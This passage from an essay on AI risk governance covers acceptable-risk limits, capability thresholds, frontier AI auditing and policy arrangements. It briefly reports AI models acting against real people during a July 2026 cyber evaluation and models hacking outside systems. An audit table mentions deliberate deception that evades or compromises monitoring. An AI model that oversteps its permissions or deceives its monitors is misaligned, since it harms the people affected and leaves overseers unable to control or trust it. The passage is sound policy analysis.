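Cost-benefit analysis compares the value of reducing a risk with the cost of reducing it. This makes trade-offs explicit, but someone has to put a price on preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation uses more than $13 million, several times the British figure. Adding up costs and benefits also doesn't show who benefits and who is in danger. A company's customers might gain a great deal from a product that mainly endangers other people.

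*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff et al., 1981) criticises the search for an acceptable level of risk, arguing that people accept options, not risks. Someone who buys a car accepts its price, convenience and danger together, compared with the other ways of getting around. If a safer car becomes available at the same price, the old car's risk may become unacceptable even though it has not changed. Similarly, a 1 in 100,000 chance that an AI model contributes to a disaster might be acceptable if the only alternative is to give up a valuable medical tool, but it would be much harder to justify if a two-week delay could remove most of the danger.

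This is a strong objection to using a numerical limit alone. A company below the limit could ignore a cheap improvement, and a company above it might have to withdraw a product that was safer than anything people would use instead. The ALARP duty addresses the first problem by requiring operators to keep looking for better options even below the upper limit. The second problem remains, but the limit is still worth keeping because, without it, a company could justify exposing a few people to a very high risk by pointing to large benefits for everyone else.

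### One death a year, or 10,000 deaths at once

Imagine two factories, each with the same 10,000 people living nearby. The first kills one neighbour every year. The second usually kills nobody, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that would kill all 10,000. The expected number of deaths is the same:

1 × 1 = 1 and 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1

Each neighbour's risk is also the same, at 1 in 10,000 a year. A limit on individual risk therefore can't distinguish between the factories, and neither can a cost-benefit analysis that gives every death the same value. But over 50 years the first factory would kill 50 people, while the second would have about a 99.5% chance of killing nobody and a 0.5% chance of killing everyone in the neighbourhood.

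Many people consider the second factory worse. An explosion would destroy families and institutions as well as individual lives, and nobody would be left to rebuild the community. The second factory's risk estimate is also harder to check. If the first factory were really killing three people a year, its neighbours would soon notice. After 50 years without an explosion at the second, its neighbours could conclude from the 3/n formula only that the yearly risk was probably below 6%, which is 600 times the original estimate.

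But giving extra weight to large disasters can lead to more deaths on average. Suppose a regulator can spend a fixed sum either on halving the risk of the explosion, which would save an average of 0.5 lives a year, or on repairs at the first factory, which would save 0.8. A regulator who chooses to reduce the risk of the explosion should expect 0.3 more deaths a year, so someone who thinks every death matters equally has a reason to object.

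Regulators have nevertheless set separate limits for large accidents. ONR's upper target for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year for a whole site, so the second factory would exceed it by a factor of ten. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants go further and require the probability of an accident to fall with the square of the number of deaths, so one that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times less likely. This rule depends on a judgment about how much worse a large disaster is than many small ones, so more data about explosions would not show whether it is right.

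### How capability thresholds hide the choice

Frontier AI developers rarely state how much risk they will accept. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Whether a capability is dangerous also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well the safeguards work.

Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model to carry out a biological attack, and the safeguards stop 90 of them. For the other ten, the model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The added chance of an attack is about:

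10 × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.9% a year

If only ten people tried, or if the safeguards stopped 99 of the 100, the added chance would be about 0.09%. The model's capability would be the same in all three cases. A company that sets its threshold at this capability level has accepted one of these risks, but outsiders can't tell which, and the company may not know either. If the company had to state that it accepted a 0.9% yearly chance of an attack, people could argue about whether that was too high.

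Companies also rely on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some baseline situation. The baseline can be what people could do before such models existed, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. For a single release, comparing with what is already available makes sense, because withholding a model may protect nobody if a competitor's model already gives the same dangerous help.

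If every company reasons this way, small increases in risk add up, just as they do when each uplift trial compares a model only with the one before it. If each release may raise the total risk by up to 10%, the risk could be more than ten times as high after 25 releases. Ziosi and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and describe a French transport principle, GAMAB, that prevents it. GAMAB also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires them to be at least as safe overall. A similar rule for AI could allow no increase in risk over the level in a fixed year, or it could cap the total increase from all models. Either version would require someone to say openly how much risk was acceptable in that year or in total.

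### Proposals for explicit limits

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk it could accept, then use that figure to help set its capability thresholds. It would still base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates were not yet reliable enough. They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

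In the biological attack example, a regulator might let a model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack. If ten attackers a year get past the safeguards, the model can raise each one's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. Testers would then look for evidence that the model helps less than that. If the safeguards became weaker or more people tried to misuse the model, the company would have to lower its capability threshold to stay within the limit.

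*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes separating the two decisions completely. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and specifies the conditions in which it applies. Engineers then test whether the system stays within that limit. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some deaths in exchange for faster travel. They argue that the authority should make this choice in public before the test, so that developers can't quietly make it themselves.

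Their example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The authority divides the permitted failure rate among the causes, according to how often each occurs. The invented figures below show how this could work for a limit of one missed pedestrian in 100,000.

| Cause of failure | How often it is present | Permitted failures when it is present | Contribution to the total |
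|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% of encounters | 4 in 100,000 | 0.4 in 100,000 |
| Scratched lens | 1% of encounters | 20 in 100,000 | 0.2 in 100,000 |
| Electronic noise | Always | 0.4 in 100,000 | 0.4 in 100,000 |
| **All causes** | | | **1 in 100,000** |

Engineers then take images that the system classifies correctly, make many slightly altered copies of each, and score how close the system comes to a wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, they can estimate how often the system would fail, even if none of the copies made it fail. They average the estimates over the images and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the result is no higher than the authority's limit.

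The division of labour is clear, but the test is less powerful than it may appear. Levy and Perl suggest a limit of one failure in a billion hours and calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample average could be from the true one. To be 99% sure that the error is no larger than d, engineers need about this many images:

n = ln(100)/(2d²)

For a margin of one in 1,000, that is about 2.3 million images. For one in a billion, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take roughly 73,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative and present the braking example as a demonstration of the idea, not a test of a real car. The scheme looks workable for moderate failure rates, but it doesn't solve the problem of showing that software almost never fails.

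The test is also poorly suited to language models. When researchers added typing errors to text, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the guarantee no longer held, although the estimates remained close to the truth. The test covers random variation within the stated conditions, not deliberate attacks or situations nobody anticipated. An authority could therefore use it for pedestrian detection long before it could use a similar test to judge whether a model helps people with weapons.

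### Can anyone estimate the risk of a catastrophe?

The main objection to explicit limits is that nobody can estimate catastrophic AI risks well enough to compare them with a limit. Suppose that, in the biological attack example, the estimates of how many people try, what share get past the safeguards, and how much help they receive could each be three times too high or too low. If all three errors went the same way, the added chance of an attack could range from about 0.03% to 24% a year. A limit of 0.1% would lie inside that range, so the estimate could not show whether the model met it.

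Experts' estimates of the overall risk also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, gave a median estimate of 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

Nuclear engineers have had similar trouble. In 1975 a major American study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated how uncertain its estimates were, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Engineers kept using such estimates to find weak points and compare designs, but they had records of pump and valve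 failures to work from, and AI developers have much less data.

Like a minimum confidence figure for safety cases, a numerical limit could encourage companies to adjust doubtful assumptions until they passed. In the example, a company could lower its risk estimate from 0.9% to under 0.1% by assuming that 10 people a year would attempt an attack, rather than 100, and that assumption would be hard to disprove.

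This is a good reason not to make a model's release depend solely on a single calculated figure. It is a weaker reason to have no limit, because a capability threshold depends on the same uncertain facts. A company that considers a certain amount of help tolerable has made assumptions about attackers and safeguards, even if it hasn't written them down. A rough estimate is also sometimes enough. If the limit were 0.01%, the whole range from 0.03% to 24% would be above it, so the company would need better safeguards whichever figure was right.

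A standard could require developers to publish the range of risk they believe each capability threshold allows, along with the assumptions that most affect that range. A public authority could then state what level of risk it considers intolerable and who bears the burden of proof when a developer's range includes that level. The authority could set numerical limits much sooner for failures that testers can count, such as missed pedestrians or leaked medical records.

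## Who should make the judgments that remain, and how can they be checked?

A public authority, a standards committee, a court or the developer itself could decide how much risk is intolerable. Who should decide depends partly on the kind of judgment. An expert judgment, such as an estimate of how much a model helps novices, should be made by someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the answer. Whoever makes a value judgment also needs legitimacy, meaning that people who dislike the decision still have reason to accept the decision-maker's right to make it.

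### The candidates

| | Knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy for value judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The best knowledge of their own models | Low, because they profit from releases | Low |
| Standards bodies | Strong on engineering, weaker on rights | Mixed, because industry supplies most members | Limited to the people who take part |
| Independent auditors | Strong, if they get access | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Low |
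| Regulators | Varies with staff and access | Fairly high | Moderate, under powers from a legislature |
| Courts | Limited, though they can hear experts | High | High when applying existing law to a case |
| Legislatures | Limited | Open to lobbying, but voters can remove members | High |
| The public | Good on their own values and circumstances | High | High, but hard to consult quickly |

Dividing a decision among these groups makes sense. For example, a legislature could set a limit on risk, a developer could estimate the risk, and an auditor could check the estimate. Public bodies can also build expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK AI Security Institute with recruiting top technical staff even though it pays less than private companies.

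The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, starting with the lack of a definition of acceptable harms. But most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction, so Parliament could have trouble enforcing even a legitimate decision.

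### Hard normative questions in European standards

European standards bodies face many value judgments because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) call these "hard normative questions" in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*. Mittelstadt explains in *From principles to ethical standards under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that to answer one, somebody has to endorse a particular interpretation of a contested idea or say which trade-off between competing interests is acceptable.

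Fairness is a good example. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes a dispute over COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. COMPAS treated African Americans unfairly by one measure and fairly by another. The invented figures below show how this can happen when a program assesses 100 people in each of two groups.

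| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged as high risk, but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of people who do not reoffend but get a flag | 20% | 5% |

The program misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in each, so the program's maker could call it fair on that second measure. But someone in Group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in Group B who would not. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three measures equal across the groups, so someone has to decide which matters most.

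Laux and colleagues describe three ways a standards body could respond. One is to answer the question itself, for instance by requiring flags to be equally reliable. This would give developers a clear rule, but technical committees tend to exclude the public and people without specialist knowledge, so it is doubtful whether they should make this choice.

A committee could instead write down whatever people already agree on. Laux and colleagues found that one major standards body had usually done this. They warn that this approach can create a false sense of safety, because the consensus may be wrong. Where there is no consensus, developers or users are left to decide. The draft European standard on AI risk management is similar, since it leaves companies to set the criteria for acceptable risk.

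Laux and colleagues prefer a third pathway, "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with a legitimate claim to decide have the information they need. The maker of the program above would have to publish every measure in the table, and a court system thinking of buying it could then decide which kind of unfairness was worse.

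This suits products that a particular hospital or court chooses for its own use. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, which can affect people worldwide who had no part in choosing it. The victims of a biological attack, for example, would have had no chance to read the developer's disclosures and decline the risk. Some evidence may also be too dangerous to publish, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment. For these models, developers would have to disclose some evidence confidentially to a regulator or auditor, and a national or international body would have to decide for everyone whether to accept the risk.

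### Do standards committees have a mandate?

According to *Standardised bias?*, the AI Act outsources many of its difficult questions. It requires developers to look for bias in their data using "appropriate" practices, and leaves standards bodies to work out what is appropriate.

Gornet and Maxwell doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to answer questions about rights. Industry mostly leads these bodies, so companies help write the rules that will govern their own conduct. Groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses have no official right to take part in the international bodies ISO and IEC, although ISO's documents make up almost 33% of the publications of the European body CEN, and the IEC's make up 73% of those of its counterpart CENELEC. Even where outside groups can take part in Europe, most experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the barriers,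 including the time required, were prohibitive.

The European Commission has some political control over standards. It can return a draft that does not meet its request, and it can write its own specifications if a standard does too little to protect fundamental rights. But Gornet and Maxwell note that it lacks the staff and technical capacity to examine every draft thoroughly. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, because people may need them to check whether a product complies with the law.

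The usual reply is that legislatures cannot write technical detail. Goodman (2023) explains in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* that the EU began leaving such detail to standards bodies in the 1980s because industries were changing faster than legislators could respond. The arrangement worked well for products such as toys and explosives. Goodman also describes AI tools built to detect COVID-19 in adults. Some researchers had used scans of children without the disease as their healthy examples, so the tools learned to recognise children instead. A standard for documenting training data might have exposed this mistake, and a specialist committee is much better placed than a parliament to write one.

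How far developers may intrude on patients' privacy to make a dataset representative is a political question. Under EU guidance, legislators should be precise enough that standards bodies do not have to make political choices, but Goodman argues that the draft AI Act left many of these choices open. He suggests developing answers in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. This could produce useful precedents, but the regulator would need authority to set them.

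Gornet and Maxwell would let standards define ways of measuring fairness, but leave regulators and judges to choose between them and decide how much unfairness is tolerable. This division is sensible for fundamental rights but too strict as a general rule for safety. The boiler committee chose a safety factor of 5, which became law when states adopted the code. An AI committee could likewise propose a limit for a legislature or regulator to adopt, as long as it explained the consequences in plain language. Otherwise, legislators who vote for "a failure rate of 10⁻⁵" may not realise they have accepted 1,000 failures in every 100 million uses.

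### Making judgment easier to check

It helps to set the criteria before seeing the result, whoever makes the judgment. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after models acted against real people during its July 2026 test. It publicly committed to tighten internet access, monitor evaluations as they ran and reconsider their design before resuming. The Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported in October that the Institute had made these changes and could resume most of its work. Because the conditions were public, the Institute could not quietly drop one, but it still decided for itself whether it had met them.

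Expert estimates are easier to trust when somebody has tested the experts. The Delphi method does not reveal which experts are usually right, but a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke tests them by adding questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. For each, the experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. If there are 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. An expert whose ranges contain only nine is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Scientists have used Cooke's method since the 1990s to assess the danger from a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

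For AI, the test questions could be about finished uplift trials whose results are not yet published. The scores would show who predicts such trials well, but those people might not be good at predicting catastrophes. The scores should not settle value judgments either, since someone who forecasts well has no special claim to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

Separating the people who evaluate evidence from those who act on it can expose a questionable decision. In November 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration asked outside advisers about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that had succeeded in one large trial and failed in another. Ten of the 11 advisers voted that the successful trial was not good enough to be the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. The agency argued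 that the drug cleared a protein from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients.

The advisers could not stop the approval, but the agency had published their votes and an objection from one of its own statisticians, so other people could see where it had departed from the advice. In 2022 Medicare, which insures older Americans, restricted coverage of the drug mostly to patients in clinical trials, and a congressional investigation criticised the agency's dealings with the manufacturer.

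None of this would have been possible if the agency had kept its reasoning secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the US government did not plan to publish its framework for reviewing frontier AI models, including its thresholds and which models it covers. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, but secret thresholds are harder to justify because they prevent outsiders from telling whether officials have treated two companies alike.

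Later review works best when decision-makers have recorded what they expected. A single accident does not prove a decision was bad, since even a sensible risk sometimes goes wrong. But suppose a regulator approves 20 models and estimates that each has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident within a year. If the estimates are right and the incidents are independent, there should be about one incident, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 400. Five incidents would therefore be strong evidence that the regulator had been too optimistic.

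### What financial auditors still have to judge

Financial auditors check companies' accounts under much more detailed standards than anyone has written for AI. Accounting standards specify what counts as income or debt, and auditing standards specify how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report the result. Auditors seek "reasonable assurance" (high but not complete confidence) that the accounts contain no material errors, meaning errors that could influence an investor's decision.

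Suppose a bank has lent $50 billion and reports a profit of $1 billion before tax. Auditors often treat errors above 5% of profit as material, which is $50 million here. The bank must also estimate what share of its loans will never be repaid. If experts could reasonably defend any figure from 2% to 2.4%, their estimates could differ by $200 million, four times the threshold for a material error. An auditor can check the bank's records and calculations, and ask whether its managers chose the most flattering figure, but no auditing standard can specify the right percentage. Under American guidance, auditors also should not rely on the 5% rule alone, because even a small error can be important if it turns a loss into a profit.

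Auditors' judgment needs checking too. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audits. In 46% of the audits that its staff examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support an opinion. The accounts in those audits were not necessarily wrong, and the inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, but the finding shows that detailed standards and professional training do not ensure careful work.

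### Auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI companies. Auditors would get confidential access to a company's models, records and staff. They would check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

The proposal covers whole companies because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. Auditors might approve a well-protected chatbot while the company's staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it might protect customer accounts well but store the model where a thief could copy it, in which case the chatbot's safeguards would not matter.

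Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
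| 2: Moderate | Several months | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

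Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits. When their paper appeared in January 2026, levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically possible, but they thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027.

As with the Common Criteria for secure computers, the levels describe how thoroughly the auditors looked, not how safe the company is, so auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. In one of the paper's examples, auditors at level 2 reproduce a company's capability tests and confirm that it followed its own release procedure. These findings would be very useful, but the procedure itself might allow too much risk.

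Audits would also need updating, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they know the subject well but may also benefit from more audits.

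Auditors may be less honest when they depend on the companies they audit. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and about 29% of audits falsely reported that the plant was within the legal limit for smoke particles. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution.

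The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered. It is still a good reason not to let AI companies choose and pay their own auditors without outside checks. Brundage and colleagues would prohibit payment by the audited company only from level 3 upwards. At the levels possible now, they rely on weaker protections, such as disclosing financial ties and limiting how soon people can move between auditors and AI companies. Appointing an outsider also doesn't guarantee a serious challenge, as the case of the Nimrod's independent adviser showed.

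### What current arrangements leave open

California's Senate Bill 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise. It requires them to disclose their practices, and public bodies then check their claims. A report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, calls this approach *Trust but Verify* (2026). The report argues that this should produce evidence for better laws later, without committing the state to rules that may soon be out of date.

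The state still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and which reported incidents to investigate first. The level of detail may matter most, because vague promises are hard to enforce, and a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise as little as possible. The law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. *Trust but Verify* recognises that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate.

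The report's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves do not show that any of them was biased, and a rule barring everyone with past or future ties to developers would exclude many of the people who understand the subject.

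The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use.
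2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it morally binding, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

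Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the White House published dates for the commitments. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, so they can hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The commitment to hire an auditor also seems to allow anything from a three-week review to several years of monitoring, so the auditors' published reports should at least state how much access they had and what they accepted without checking.

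Britain also relies on cooperation. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The Institute says it does not want to mandate requirements. Trying practices before standardizing them is sensible when the technology changes quickly, and developers may share problems more openly with an adviser than with an inspector. But the plan depends on developers being willing to take part. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not ensure any action when the government and the company assess a model differently.

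### Self-serving discretion and box-ticking

A company that has discretion over safety may use it to protect its own interests. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies do not always use discretion this way. While preparing to sell shares, Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold. But outsiders usually hear only about the judgments a company chooses to disclose.

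Precise rules create the opposite danger, that a company will meet the rule while defeating its purpose. One American accounting rule let companies keep a partnership's debts off their own books if, among other conditions, outside investors supplied at least 3% of its capital. Enron set up partnerships to meet this test while keeping much of the risk itself. Shortly before it went bankrupt, Enron had to correct several years of accounts because one of the partnerships had fallen short of the 3%. An AI developer could similarly meet a rule requiring 200 hours of outside red-teaming by hiring the least experienced team that qualified.

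Research on accounting suggests that neither precise rules nor judgment is safe on its own. Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley (2002) studied 515 cases in which auditors at a large firm believed that a client's managers had tried to manipulate reported profits. Managers tended to arrange transactions to fit the rules when the rules were precise, and to make convenient judgments when they were vague. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers had matched their method to the type of rule in this way.

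British company law combines the two approaches. Directors normally have to follow detailed accounting rules, but if the result would be misleading even with extra information, they must depart from the rules and explain why. An AI standard could impose a similar duty on developers to report a model and add safeguards if they had good reason to think it was dangerous, even if it stayed below every numerical threshold. Developers would need a regulator's agreement to use the same exception to remove safeguards, because they would profit from doing so and, as Meehl found, experts tend to see too many exceptions. Employees would also need legal protection if they reported a developer that ignored this duty. California's law already protects some employees who report serious dangers, while the Commons committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers among Britain's ten gaps.
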